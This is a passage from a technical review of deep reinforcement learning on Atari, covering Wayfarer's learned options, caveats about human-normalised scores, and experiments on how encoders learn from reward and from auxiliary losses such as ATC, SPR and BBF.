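Lintunen and Machado's Wayfarer learns to recognise distant places from its own experience, without using the score. It turns what it learns into options, which are skills that last several steps, such as crossing a room or climbing down a ladder. Its main network can choose one of ten options or one of the 18 joystick actions.

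Wayfarer has three networks, each with its own encoder. The representation network learns features that change slowly as the agent plays. It trains on pairs of screens a few steps apart, and its loss penalises any feature that differs much between them. A constant feature would incur no penalty, so the loss also requires the features to differ from one another. The result approximates the Laplacian representation. In a game with several rooms, a slow feature might have one value throughout the first room and another in the next, like the slow patterns in Lyle and Rowland's theory.

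Not every slow feature is useful. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, the slowest feature at first followed the two slowest cars, which the player can't influence. Lintunen and Machado therefore also train the encoder to predict from a pair of screens which action the agent took. With this addition, the slowest feature followed the chicken.

The skill network then learns two options for each slow feature $u_i$, one that raises it and one that lowers it. The intrinsic reward for raising it is the change over three steps:

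$$r^{i+} = u_i(x_{t+3}) - u_i(x_t)$$

The opposite option gets the same quantity with the sign reversed, so five features give ten options. Each option ends with probability 0.2 at every step, so it lasts five steps on average.

The main network learns the value of actions and options from the game score alone. As in Agent57, the signals that don't depend on the score change what the agent experiences but don't train the encoder that plays the game. In Montezuma's Revenge, the main network tended to select options soon after the agent discovered a room, and single actions once the room was familiar.

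Lintunen and Machado tested Wayfarer on ten games that Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues had selected as challenging. They used sticky actions, five runs per game and 200 million frames. Wayfarer's human-normalised scores had a median of 0.69, an interquartile mean of 0.65 and a mean of 0.54. The mean is lower largely because of Skiing, where Wayfarer scored far below random play. Without that game, the mean would be about 0.71. The median is a fragile summary of these ten games because it is the midpoint between two distant scores, 0.49 on Private Eye and 0.88 on Montezuma's Revenge.

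At 100 million frames, Wayfarer's median score was 2.51 times that of a version without options, its interquartile mean 1.44 times and its mean 1.21 times. Each version had only three runs per game, so the direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. Another version used options only when exploring and didn't learn their value. It was competitive in the hardest exploration games but worse overall, which suggests that in those games the options help mainly by taking the agent to new places.

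The following table gives average scores for Wayfarer and other agents. All except Rainbow played with sticky actions.

| Game | Human | Rainbow, 200M frames | Wayfarer, 200M | MEME, 200M | MEME, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 40 | 4,187 | 2,890 | 9,429 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 160 | 34,418 | 90,596 | 100,775 |
| Venture | 1,188 | 0 | 1,619 | 2,318 | 2,583 |
| Pitfall! | 6,464 | 0 | −3 | 236 | 7,821 |
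| Skiing | −4,337 | −14,730 | −29,709 | −3,339 | −3,306 |
| Solaris | 12,327 | 2,055 | 1,935 | 13,124 | 28,386 |

Wayfarer's gains over Rainbow are largest where reward is hard to find. In Private Eye, one of its options learned in only 6% of the training run to reach a gun about 600 correct decisions away. Rainbow also had easier conditions, including information about lost lives. But options did not help with delayed reward in Skiing or Solaris, and Wayfarer's discount factor was still 0.99.

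The most revealing failure is Pitfall!, where Wayfarer never achieved a positive score. A fifth of the way through training, it had options that crossed a deadly puddle, jumped over holes and travelled underground. But its main network learned the value of using them from the game's score, which mostly falls before it rises. This is consistent with negative rewards still discouraging the agent, though the treasure may also have been too far away.

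Lintunen and Machado claim that Wayfarer has the best results on these ten games only among agents that learn from a single copy of the game. They rate it as equal to DreamerV3, which learns partly from imagined play and uses several copies. MEME, which also uses many copies, had higher average scores than Wayfarer in eight of the ten games after the same number of frames, including Private Eye and Pitfall!. Wayfarer scored higher in Montezuma's Revenge and slightly higher in Pong.

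### How far scores measure a ceiling

The human reference score is easy to beat in some games. In Tennis it is −8.3, a clear loss, so an agent that avoids playing and scores zero gets a normalised score of 154%. MuZero scored exactly zero, which counts as superhuman. In Double Dunk, a basketball game, the human reference is only 2.2 points better than random play. DQN lost by 8.7 points on average in Machado and colleagues' runs, a normalised score of 450%.

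Toromanoff and colleagues raised this objection in 2019 and compared agents with human world records instead of a tester's scores. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues accept that the usual human reference may underestimate what people can do, and that all agents were still far from the best possible play in some games. An agent that beats this reference in all 57 games no longer fails completely at any of them, but it may still play far worse than a skilled person. Skiing is an exception, since the human score of −4,337 is close to the best possible score of −3,272.

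Reward clipping can also lower DQN's game scores even when learning works, because DQN counts a reward of 10 and a reward of 1,600 both as 1. R2D2, Agent57, MEME and Wayfarer instead compress the values they learn with a function close to a square root. Agent57's version turns 10 into about 2.3 and 1,600 into about 41, so larger rewards still count for more.

No single discount factor suits every game. With a discount factor of 0.9999, an R2D2 agent came close to the human reference in Skiing but scored 14,815 in Solaris, where a version with a lower discount factor and a longer training window scored 52,501. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues found that a high discount factor made learning very unstable across the full set of games, so Agent57 adjusts it for each game.

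Scores also depend on the evaluation rules. Machado and colleagues ended every episode after five minutes, while the studies of Agent57 and Wayfarer allowed 30. A careful player that scores steadily could collect up to six times as many points under the longer limit. Agent57's published scores are the highest averages it reached at any time during training. By that measure it scored 18,756 in Pitfall!, but Kapturowski and colleagues list its score after 90 billion frames as 13,655.

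DQN's average score in the same game can vary widely between experiments. In Skiing, Machado and colleagues' DQN averaged −12,447, better than random play, while the DQN runs that Lintunen and Machado cite averaged −18,482, worse than random. In Private Eye, the first averaged 3,968 and the second 132. Both experiments used 200 million frames and five runs per game, but they differed in episode length, sticky actions and other settings.

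## Experiments that separate the encoder from the policy

Slow learning or a low score can come from the encoder or from the layers that turn its features into actions. In a DQN one loss trains both, so scores alone cannot show which is responsible. Researchers have therefore changed one part at a time. They have erased a trained agent's output weights while keeping its features, trained the encoder without reward, and given the agent the positions of objects instead of the screen. If training the encoder is the slow part, an agent that can skip some of that training should learn faster or score higher.

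Most of these experiments used actor-critic agents. An actor-critic network outputs the probability of each action (the actor) and the predicted return (the critic), usually using an encoder like a DQN's. It learns from recent play, often from several copies of the game at once, and doesn't need a large replay memory.

### Resetting the outputs of a trained agent

Shelhamer and colleagues trained agents with A3C, an actor-critic algorithm, on a network the size of the 2013 DQN. They then destroyed the weights of the policy and value outputs, kept the other layers, and trained the whole network again on the same game. The agent recovered its policy far faster than it had first learned it. They call this gap a "representation learning bottleneck", arguing that the reset agent faced the same exploration and optimisation problems as a new one and differed only in its features.

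The layer sizes imply that, for a game with 18 actions, the reset erased only about 4,900 of the network's 680,000 weights, or 0.7%. The dense layer of 256 units survived, and training on reward had shaped those units so that a single linear layer could compute the right action and value from them. In the extreme case, one unit could equal the predicted return, the trivial representation that Bellemare and colleagues describe, and the new value output would have only one weight to learn. The fast recovery shows that most of what the agent had learned lay below the outputs, but not how the original training time was divided between the convolutional layers and the dense layer, which already contains knowledge of the task.

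Exploration also becomes easier after a reset. The new outputs start with an arbitrary policy, but the old features already group screens that call for the same action. A single point scored by chance can then correct the agent's behaviour on all the screens in a group, so the agent reaches the next reward sooner. The original agent also had to play well enough to reach the later parts of a game before it could learn features for them. The reset agent starts with those features, so some of the time it saves is time the original agent spent reaching those parts. Resetting the dense layer as well, and keeping only the convolutional layers, would be a stricter test.

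### Pretraining on random play

Another experiment by Shelhamer and colleagues avoids this problem because the network learned its features before the agent had any policy. For each of six games, they collected 100,000 transitions of random play and trained the network to classify the reward as positive, zero or negative, to find the one screen in a short sequence that came from another moment, and to identify which action the agent had taken between screens. They then discarded the layers specific to these tasks and trained the rest on reward as usual.

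With all three tasks combined, pretraining gave 2.7 times the data efficiency over the first 10 million iterations and 1.3 times over the full 60 million. The measure is the area under the learning curve, so a factor of 2.7 does not mean that the agent needed 2.7 times less play. By a more direct measure, pretrained agents reached 95% of the best score 1.4 times as fast on average. Their final scores, as a percentage of those of an agent without pretraining, hardly changed unless the pretraining went wrong:

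| Pretraining task | Pong | Q*bert | Seaquest | Space Invaders | Beam Rider | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 101% | 111% | 102% | 105% | 99% | 110% |
| Reward | 100% | 101% | 100% | 91% | 97% | 96% |
| Misplaced screen | 99% | 105% | 101% | 102% | 61% | 37% |
| Action taken | 100% | 97% | 101% | 100% | 96% | 102% |
| Autoencoder | 100% | 82% | 99% | 107% | 51% | 62% |

With three runs per game, differences of a few per cent mean little. The autoencoder was mostly harmful, as the earlier argument about Breakout's ball suggests. Better-scaled starting weights do not seem to explain the gains, because a random initialisation calibrated to provide them had little effect. But Shelhamer and colleagues leave open whether the pretrained features captured something about the game or merely made the weights easier to train.

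The advantage was largest early in training, when the agent's play still resembled the random play in the pretraining data. Over the whole run it was a factor of 1.3, which is modest for a supposed bottleneck, but 100,000 random transitions contain few screens from later in a game. Training on both kinds of loss at once, as the UNREAL agent and its successors do, keeps the data up to date, and in Pong it beat pretraining for every task.

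### What reward-trained features leave out

Shelhamer and colleagues used a test called a probe to find out what information is in features learned from reward. They froze trained agents, attached new outputs to the last hidden layer, and trained only these outputs on the pretraining tasks, using screens from the agent's own final play. They compared the results with those of networks trained end-to-end on the same tasks.

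| Probe task | Pong | Q*bert | Seaquest | Space Invaders | Beam Rider | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 99% | 63% | 67% | 29% | 25% | 44% |
| Misplaced screen | 91% | 33% | 43% | 38% | 42% | 117% |
| Action taken | 56% | 62% | 58% | 69% | 62% | 81% |

Most results are more than 30% below those from end-to-end training. The results for identifying the misplaced screen may be worse than they look, because guessing is right a quarter of the time. The probes did even worse on screens from random play. Shelhamer and colleagues suggest that the features are narrowly tuned to the task and the current policy.

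In Space Invaders and Beam Rider, the features were poor at predicting the next reward even though they were trained only on reward, probably because the critic predicts a sum over roughly the next hundred steps. When points come often, this sum barely depends on whether a point arrives now or a few steps later. In Pong, where points are rarer, the probe for reward did almost as well as end-to-end training.

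These agents played well without the missing information. If information doesn't affect the value or the choice of action, it is of no use to them until they try to play differently, so leaving it out isn't necessarily a fault. The probes also read only the last hidden layer, and the convolutional layers may represent much more that the dense layer then discards.

### Training the encoder without reward

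Stooke and colleagues cut the connection altogether. Their agents learned to act from reward, but the reward-based loss never updated the convolutional layers. Those learned only from Augmented Temporal Contrast (ATC), a task in which the network has to match each screen with the one that follows shortly after it. In the Atari experiments, an update works as follows:

1. The program draws 512 observations from recent play, each a stack of four images, and pairs each with the observation three agent steps later, a fifth of a second of play.
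2. It shifts some of the images by up to four pixels, so that exact pixel positions are a less reliable clue.
3. The encoder and a further linear layer turn each earlier observation into a code of 256 numbers. A small network then adjusts this code to predict the later one, which gives $p_i$.
4. A slowly updated copy of the encoder turns each later observation into a code $\bar c_{i+}$.
5. The program scores every possible pairing as $p_i W \bar c_{j+}$, where $W$ is a learned matrix, and updates the network to raise the score of the true pair relative to the others.

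The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\exp(p_i W \bar c_{i+})}{\sum_j \exp(p_i W \bar c_{j+})}\right]$$

The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the true match. Identifying the match among 512 candidates takes 9 bits of information, which the task provides whether or not the agent scores. A reward that arrives on one step in 100 provides about 0.08 bits per step. This is LeCun's argument on a small scale. However, the 9 bits are about which screen follows which, and much of that may be irrelevant to playing the game.

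The agents used PPO, an actor-critic algorithm, with sticky actions and eight runs per game. When Augmented Temporal Contrast (ATC) alone trained the encoder, they matched end-to-end training in five of eight Atari games and did worse in the other three, particularly Breakout and Space Invaders. In those three, ATC still improved on end-to-end training when reward also trained the encoder, with ATC used either as an auxiliary loss or to set the starting weights. In Space Invaders, pretraining on 100,000 transitions of random play was enough to help.

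Reward is therefore often unnecessary for training the convolutional layers. But replacing reward as their training signal left scores about the same in five games, and it should have raised them if reward-trained features had been the main limit on these agents. Either reward already trained the encoder adequately in those games, or something else limited both agents. The experiment also doesn't show how well reward trains the rest of the network, because the dense layer still learned from reward. The agents had the same convolutional filters and 512-unit dense layer as a DQN, in which the encoder holds less than 5% of the weights.

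The clearest case of a failing encoder comes from outside Atari, in a laser tag game set in a 3D maze. The agent often sees its opponents but rarely tags one by chance. An agent that learned from reward alone stayed at an average score of zero, while one with a detached ATC encoder learned to score. Both agents chose and improved their actions in the same way, so the difference comes from how the encoder learned. The result fits the theory that an encoder learns little while almost every reward is zero. It also shows why exploration and features are hard to separate, since an agent that can recognise opponents will tag them more often and so get more reward.

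### Why small, fast objects get lost

Stooke and colleagues mapped where in the Breakout image the encoders were most active. An encoder trained on a weaker version of ATC responded mostly to the paddle, while the encoder from a fully trained end-to-end agent responded to the area near the ball. A network can often match two screens a fifth of a second apart by using the paddle or the pattern of remaining bricks and ignoring the ball. Reward discourages this shortcut because the ball's position determines whether the agent will score or lose a life.

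Stooke and colleagues got better features by making the matching task harder. They filled each batch with short sequences of consecutive screens, so that many of the wrong answers showed nearly the same bricks as the right one. Together with the random shifts, this moved the encoder's activity towards the ball. The sequences helped significantly in Breakout but made no difference in the other Atari games tested. The shifts often made the network worse at matching screens even as the agent's scores improved, so success at matching is a poor guide to how useful the features are.

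Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, measured the problem across 22 games. They used the games' source code to find where the console stores the positions of objects, the score and other facts. They then trained encoders in several ways, froze them, and tested whether a linear classifier could recover these facts from the features. The results are F1 scores, which combine missed and false answers into one number with a maximum of 1:

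| Encoder training | Small objects | Player's character | Score, clock and lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Autoencoder | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Predicting the next screen's pixels | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Matching whole screens over time (CPC) | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Matching patches over time (ST-DIM) | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Correct answers | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

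Small objects, such as balls and missiles, were the hardest to recover with every method, including training on the correct answers. The autoencoder did no better on them than random weights. Pixel-based losses barely penalise a network for missing a few pixels. Losses based on matching whole screens have a different weakness, which was most obvious in Boxing, where the on-screen clock alone nearly identifies which screen comes next. The CPC encoder scored 0.79 on the clock but only 0.15 and 0.04 on the opponent's horizontal and vertical position. ST-DIM, the method that Anand and colleagues proposed, also matches small patches of the screen, so the clock doesn't help it match patches elsewhere. It scored 0.92 on the clock, and 0.51 and 0.38 on the opponent's position.

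ATC compares one code for the whole screen, so in principle it has the same weakness. Yet when Stooke and colleagues tested frozen encoders in four games, ATC did better than ST-DIM and was the only reward-free method to match end-to-end training in Gravitar and Breakout. Evidently, features are not always better for playing a game when a classifier can recover more facts about the game from them.

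The frozen encoders also suggest that ATC can learn the features it needs for Breakout when it trains on screens from good play. These encoders were trained on the replay memories of DQNs that already played well, averaging 279 points in Breakout. A detached encoder that trains while the agent is still learning gets screens from weaker play at first, and its features keep changing while the policy uses them. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the effect of these changing features needs study. Reward still influenced the frozen encoders' training data, because the DQNs that produced it were trained with reward.

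Stooke and colleagues also tried one frozen encoder for several games. Training it on all eight games together lowered scores in three of them, and doubling the number of filters recovered part of the loss. Encoders trained on seven games and tested on the eighth usually did worse than encoders trained on that game but much better than random encoders, so features learned without reward transfer only partly to a new Atari game.

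### Playing from the console's memory

A more drastic test gives the network the contents of the Atari's memory instead of images. Those 128 bytes hold the positions of objects, timers and everything else the game keeps track of. Bellemare and colleagues point out that the memory is also Markovian, meaning that what happens next depends only on its current contents and the player's action. One reading can therefore replace the stack of four images.

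In *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600*, Sygnowski and Michalewski (2016) trained DQNs on the console's 128 bytes of memory in three games. The smaller network had two hidden layers of 128 units, and the larger had four. They compared these networks with a DQN that learned from the screen, which followed the 2013 design, and with a linear learner from earlier work that also used the memory.

| Input and network | Breakout | Seaquest | Bowling |
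|---|---|---|---|
| Screen, DQN | 213 | 1,808 | 54 |
| Memory, smaller DQN | 100 | 1,360 | 58 |
| Memory, larger DQN | 178 | 2,680 | 66 |
| Memory, linear learner | 4 | 594 | 29 |

The larger memory-based DQN scored 16% less than the screen-based one in Breakout, 48% more in Seaquest and 23% more in Bowling. If learning to interpret images were the main limit on DQN's scores, access to the complete state of the game should have raised them much more. In Seaquest, the memory-based network's 2,680 points were less than a tenth of the human expert's 28,010.

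The DQN scores come from the best evaluation during training, which inflates the results of agents whose scores fluctuate, and those of the memory-based agents fluctuated widely. In Breakout, the best networks of every design scored about 30% lower when retested. The learning curves are too erratic to show which input led to faster learning, but training on memory took about half as much computing time per round for networks with the same number of layers.

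A network must also learn to interpret memory. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023), in *OCAtari*, note that a single byte may combine an object's type, orientation and offset, and that much of the memory is irrelevant to play. A dense layer is not suited to memory in the way that a convolutional layer is suited to images. The linear learner scored only 4 points in Breakout, which shows that the raw state still needs a lot of processing.

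### Playing from object positions

OCAtari removes most of this difficulty by converting the memory into a list of objects with their types, sizes and positions. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on the horizontal and vertical positions of every moving object in the last two frames, with three runs per game. After 20 million frames, these agents did at least as well as pixel-based PPO agents in eight games, with a network of only two 64-unit layers and no tuning. The list leaves out fixed scenery, so an agent in Ms. Pac-Man has to discover the maze by running into its walls.

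A group with some of the same members later rewrote the games to run on graphics processors and supply object positions directly (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026, *JAXtari*). They trained PPO agents on 15 games from either positions or pixels, and sized the first layer of the position-based network to have as many parameters as the convolutional layers it replaced. The learning curves for the two inputs differed, but the group drew no general conclusion about which input needs less play. Training for the same 100 million steps took an average of 8 minutes from positions and 32 from pixels, mainly because with positions the program could skip drawing the screen and run more copies of the game at once.

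Montezuma's Revenge and Skiing remained as hard for standard algorithms in the rewritten versions as in the originals. Giving an agent object positions is unlikely to be enough to solve either game. An agent that knows exactly where the key is must still learn that the key is worth 100 points, and an agent with a list of gates must still learn that missing one leads to a penalty at the finish.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff et al., 2025) tested intermediate inputs. It kept the convolutional network but simplified the image, for example by blacking out everything except the objects or by giving each type of object its own image. In Ms. Pac-Man, PPO scored 3,174 from ordinary pixels, 5,880 with the background removed and 7,188 with a separate image for each object type. In River Raid, scores ranged from 7,849 to 8,160 across all the inputs, and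 in Pong every agent won 21–0. Simplifying the image can therefore more than double a score, but in some games it makes little or no difference.

An agent that is given the exact positions of objects can still learn the wrong thing from them. Blüml and colleagues changed Pong so that the opponent stops moving while the ball travels towards the agent. The pixel-based agent went from winning by 21 points to losing by about 4. An agent that received the exact attributes of every object lost by 21, the worst possible result, while one that saw the ordinary image without its background still won by 20. The agent with exact attributes had the ball's position but had still learned to follow the opponent's paddle. Tests in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* also showed that object-based agents cope better with changes in appearance but still use shortcuts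 that fail when the rules of movement change.

Removing the background can also lower an agent's score. When Blüml and colleagues straightened the river in River Raid, the pixel-based agent still scored 6,689, while the agents that had never seen the banks scored between 2,705 and 2,932.

### How far the results apply to DQN

Only the memory experiment trained DQNs. A3C, PPO and DQN can all use the same convolutional layers, so findings about what these layers can represent, including their difficulty with small objects, should carry over to DQN. Findings about how well reward trains the layers are less certain to carry over, because the encoder receives a different error in each algorithm. In PPO, the critic's targets combine rewards from many steps, and the actor's loss affects the probabilities of all actions. A standard DQN corrects the value of one action at a time, towards a target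 that contains a single reward. Its encoder probably gets a weaker signal when rewards are sparse, so a DQN might gain more than PPO from a separate encoder loss. It might also gain less, because even with excellent features it would still pass information about rewards back one step at a time.

A reset would also work differently in a DQN. Unless the researchers emptied its replay memory, the agent could relearn from stored play without finding any reward again. Its new outputs would have to learn how large each action value is, partly through repeated updates of the target network, whereas an actor only needs to learn which actions to prefer. A DQN might therefore recover slowly even if its features were just as good.

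The baseline that Shelhamer and colleagues used offers an indirect comparison. Their A3C agent had a network of the same capacity as the 2013 DQN and learned from reward alone. It scored 18,028 in Q*bert, where that DQN scored 1,952. In Breakout it scored 367 to DQN's 168, but in Seaquest only 1,756 to DQN's 1,705. The amount of training may account for part of the difference. But a small encoder trained on reward was good enough for nine times DQN's score in Q*bert, so neither the encoder's size nor training it on reward can have limited DQN's score there.

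## Experiments that add other training signals to reward

An agent can also train its encoder on reward and other signals together. The encoder then learns from a weighted sum of a reward-based loss and one or more auxiliary losses. If reward alone gives the encoder too little to learn from, the auxiliary losses should let the agent reach the same score with less play. However, most agents with auxiliary losses also train on each piece of experience more often than a DQN does, and this alone can raise scores considerably.

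### UNREAL's three extra tasks

In *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) built the best-known early example, an agent called UNREAL. It is based on A3C, the actor-critic algorithm that Shelhamer and colleagues also used. Its network has the convolutional layers of the 2013 DQN, followed by a recurrent layer that summarises what the agent has seen so far. UNREAL stores its latest 2,000 steps of play and trains on three extra tasks after every 20 steps.

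Pixel control gives the network many more things to predict. The program divides the central 80 × 80 pixels of the image into a grid of 20 × 20 cells and treats the average pixel change in each cell since the last frame as a reward. The network uses a multi-step form of Q-learning to learn how much change each action could eventually cause in each cell. With 17 actions, this adds 6,800 outputs, none of which depends on the game score. The agent never acts on these predictions, which serve only to train the layers it shares with the policy. Those layers have to represent what the player can move or affect to predict the changes well.

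In the reward prediction task, the network receives three successive observations and classifies the next reward as positive, negative or zero. UNREAL samples the examples so that half of them lead to a non-zero reward. If one step in 100 gave a reward, the correct answer would carry an average of about 0.08 bits of information under ordinary sampling and at least one bit after rebalancing. Rebalancing concentrates training on the screens that come just before a reward, though it adds no new information about the score. A critic trained on such a sample would overestimate how often rewards arrive. The reward predictor can safely use the sample because the agent doesn't rely on the predictor's output to choose actions.

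The third task, value replay, repeats the critic's ordinary training on stored sequences of play. A3C otherwise learns from each sequence once and then discards it. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{A3C}} + \lambda_{\text{VR}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{VR}} + \lambda_{\text{PC}}\sum_c \mathcal{L}^{(c)}_{Q} + \lambda_{\text{RP}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{RP}}$$

where VR is value replay, PC is pixel control with one term for each cell $c$, and RP is reward prediction. Only pixel control is free of reward. The other two tasks make heavier use of rewards that the agent already has.

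Jaderberg and colleagues tested UNREAL on 13 levels of Labyrinth, a set of 3D games, mostly mazes. On average, UNREAL reached A3C's best score in a tenth of the steps, and its mean final score was 87% of the human reference, compared with 54% for A3C. Adding any one of the three tasks improved A3C, and combining them helped further, so both the new signal and the reuse of old rewards contributed.

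On 57 Atari games, UNREAL averaged 880% of the human score, with a median of 250%. These figures are hard to compare with DQN's because Jaderberg and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of learning rate and exploration setting on each game and averaged the best three, while DQN used the same settings for every game. They tuned A3C the same way, and UNREAL still beat it. The tenfold speed-up comes from the mazes and may not carry over to Atari. The team gave pixel control a weight 10 to 100 times smaller on Atari than in the mazes, because the amount of pixel change varies so much between Atari games.

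Jaderberg and colleagues also compared pixel control with simpler tasks on three maze levels. Reconstructing the current image sped up early learning but led to a lower final score than A3C alone. Predicting the next change in the pixels worked better, and pixel control, which means learning to control those changes, worked best. They suspect that reconstruction makes the network focus on irrelevant scenery, since objects worth points are rarely in view. The autoencoders that Shelhamer and colleagues tested on Atari had a similar weakness.

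### Predicting features instead of pixels

Most later work on auxiliary losses used Atari 100k. The CURL agent takes two random crops of the same stack of screens and trains its encoder to match one to the other, rather than to crops from other moments. Augmented Temporal Contrast uses a similar loss but matches screens separated in time. Because CURL's two crops show the same moment, its encoder can match them without learning what the player's actions do.

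SPR, short for self-predictive representations, makes actions part of the task. It starts from the features of the current screen and the actions that the agent took next. A small network uses these to predict the features of the next five screens, one after another. A copy of the encoder that receives no gradient computes the actual features $\bar z$, and the loss measures how closely the predictions $\hat z$ point in the same direction:

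$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPR}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{5} \frac{\hat z_{t+k}\cdot \bar z_{t+k}}{\lVert \hat z_{t+k}\rVert\,\lVert \bar z_{t+k}\rVert}$$

SPR doesn't have to reproduce pixels, so its encoder need not represent visual details that are irrelevant to play. It also uses no negative examples, so the encoder could minimise SPR's loss by giving every screen the same features. The value loss discourages this because it trains the same encoder and requires features that distinguish good positions from bad ones.

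### Learning a model of the game

EfficientZero, a more sample-efficient version of MuZero, predicts the next features, the reward and the value from the current features and a possible action. Before each move, it uses these predictions to plan by searching through many sequences of actions. MuZero's training targets all derive from reward, directly or through the search. EfficientZero adds a loss that pulls the predicted features towards those of the actual next screen. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) describes this objective as extremely similar to SPR's. EfficientZero reached an IQM of at least 1, the human reference level, before any agent without a learned model did.

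DreamerV3 predicts the screen itself. At each step, it predicts its internal state from the past, then corrects that state using the new screen. It trains the predicted state to match the corrected one, and trains other parts of the network to reproduce the screen and predict the reward. The policy then trains on sequences generated by the model. The encoder therefore gets a richer signal than reward alone, and the policy gets far more practice than the two hours of real play. We can't tell from DreamerV3's score alone how much each contributes.

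### What BBF combines

BBF, the agent that Schwarzer and colleagues introduced in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, reached the human level without planning or imagined play. It is a direct descendant of DQN and Rainbow, with these changes:

- It keeps the SPR loss.
- It makes eight updates per agent step, or about 800,000 in total, compared with 25,000 for a standard DQN.
- After every 40,000 updates, it resets the final layers to random weights and moves the encoder's weights halfway towards random ones. This counteracts a loss of plasticity that heavy reuse of data tends to cause.
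- Its encoder is a 15-layer residual network, in which blocks of layers add their output to their input. Each layer is four times the usual width.
- After each reset, its targets start with ten steps of real rewards and shorten to three, while the discount factor rises from 0.97 to 0.997.
- Weight decay, a constant pull on the weights towards zero, limits overfitting.

*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *NASDAQ* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compare BBF and earlier agents. The table gives human-normalised scores.

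| Agent | Reward-free training signal | Mean | Median | IQM | Scores from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-efficient Rainbow | None | 0.350 | 0.189 | 0.183 | Chen and colleagues |
| DrQ | None, but it shifts the images at random | 0.465 | 0.313 | 0.280 | Chen and colleagues |
| Enhanced Rainbow | None | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.35 | Liu and colleagues |
| SPR | Features of the next screens | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.43 | Liu and colleagues |
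| DreamerV3 | Screens and internal states | 1.120 | 0.466 | 0.490 | Chen and colleagues |
| BBF | Features of the next screens | 2.247 | 0.917 | 1.045 | Chen and colleagues |

Scores for the same agent vary between papers. Liu and colleagues report an IQM of 0.54 for DreamerV3, while *From Observations to Events* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.521. A difference of about 0.05 between two agents is therefore weak evidence that one is better, unless the same team ran both.

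### What BBF loses without each part

When Schwarzer and colleagues removed only the SPR loss from BBF, performance dropped substantially. This is good evidence that a reward-free signal helps even an agent that already reuses its data heavily. They note that the result seems to contradict a 2022 paper in which Li and colleagues argued that self-supervision does not improve reinforcement learning from pixels. However, they go too far in saying that every agent in their main comparison uses self-supervision, because the comparison includes data-efficient Rainbow, which by their own account is just an existing algorithm with different settings.

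Much of BBF's score comes from sources other than the SPR loss. Its predecessor, SR-SPR, already combined that loss with resets and a high replay ratio, but BBF scored about 0.45 IQM higher at every replay ratio tested. Both agents have the same auxiliary loss, so this gain must come from the larger network, the stronger resets and the other changes to training. At eight updates per step, the gain is more than 40% of BBF's score.

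BBF's ablations also show that replay ratio, resets and width depend on one another. More updates per step raised the scores of both BBF and SR-SPR, but many algorithms cannot benefit from them without resets or something similar. Removing BBF's resets clearly lowered its score, and weakening them to SR-SPR's level lowered it too. SR-SPR performed best at one or two times the standard width and collapsed in wider networks even though it had the SPR loss, so an auxiliary loss is evidently not enough to make a large network useful. BBF kept improving up to four times the standard width and did about equally well at eight. The moving-average copy of the network that BBF uses for its targets, which earlier Atari 100k agents had often left out, also became critical once the network was large.

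Schwarzer and colleagues then checked whether they had tuned BBF too closely to the 26 games of Atari 100k. On 29 other games, removing individual components generally reduced performance even more than on the original 26. With sticky actions, BBF roughly matched a DQN trained on 500 times as much play, both on the original 26 games and the other 29.

When the agents played ten times longer, for one million steps at two updates per step, SPR and SR-SPR levelled off, and SR-SPR's lead over SPR disappeared. BBF kept improving and matched the score that Rainbow reaches after 20 million steps. All three agents used the SPR loss, so it did not by itself prevent an early plateau.

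### The case for more updates

Some researchers think that the gains credited to auxiliary losses and learned models come mainly from extra training. Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, made this argument about SimPLe, the agent from *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*. SimPLe learns to predict the game's next frames and trains its policy in the resulting simulation. For every 6,400 steps of real play, it takes at least 800,000 simulated ones. A DQN that kept its usual rate of 0.25 updates per step across all of these, real and simulated, would make about 31.5 updates per real step. The simulation can contain no more information about the game than the real play it was learned from, so Kielak suspected that the extra updates caused the improvement.

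Kielak took an ordinary Rainbow agent, which learns only from reward, and raised its replay ratio from 0.25 to 8. To suit the shorter run, the agent also reduced its random exploration sooner and refreshed its target network more often. After 100,000 steps, it beat SimPLe, which uses a learned model, in 13 of the 26 games and lost in the other 13. Its median score was 20.4% of the human reference, compared with 10.2% for SimPLe and 2.3% for the Rainbow baseline in SimPLe's own paper. In Freeway, which had been the strongest evidence for the learned model, SimPLe scored 16.7 and Kielak's Rainbow scored 25. Training took less than 24 hours on eight processor cores, while SimPLe needed more than three weeks.

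Kielak found a similar pattern in Episodic Backward Update, a variant of DQN that replays whole episodes from end to beginning so that rewards spread to earlier steps faster. After 2.5 million steps, it beat a standard DQN in 20 of 25 games, but it beat a DQN with four times as many updates in only 14.

Kielak's case looks stronger on the median than on the mean. The mean of the same 26 normalised scores is about 37% for SimPLe and 29% for the retrained Rainbow, and most of the gap comes from Boxing and Crazy Climber, where SimPLe did much better. Kielak also chose eight updates per step because it gave the best results, although SimPLe was presumably tuned too. A larger limitation is that neither competing method in these experiments resembles CURL or SPR, because SimPLe uses its predictions to produce more training data and Episodic Backward Update has no reward-free signal.

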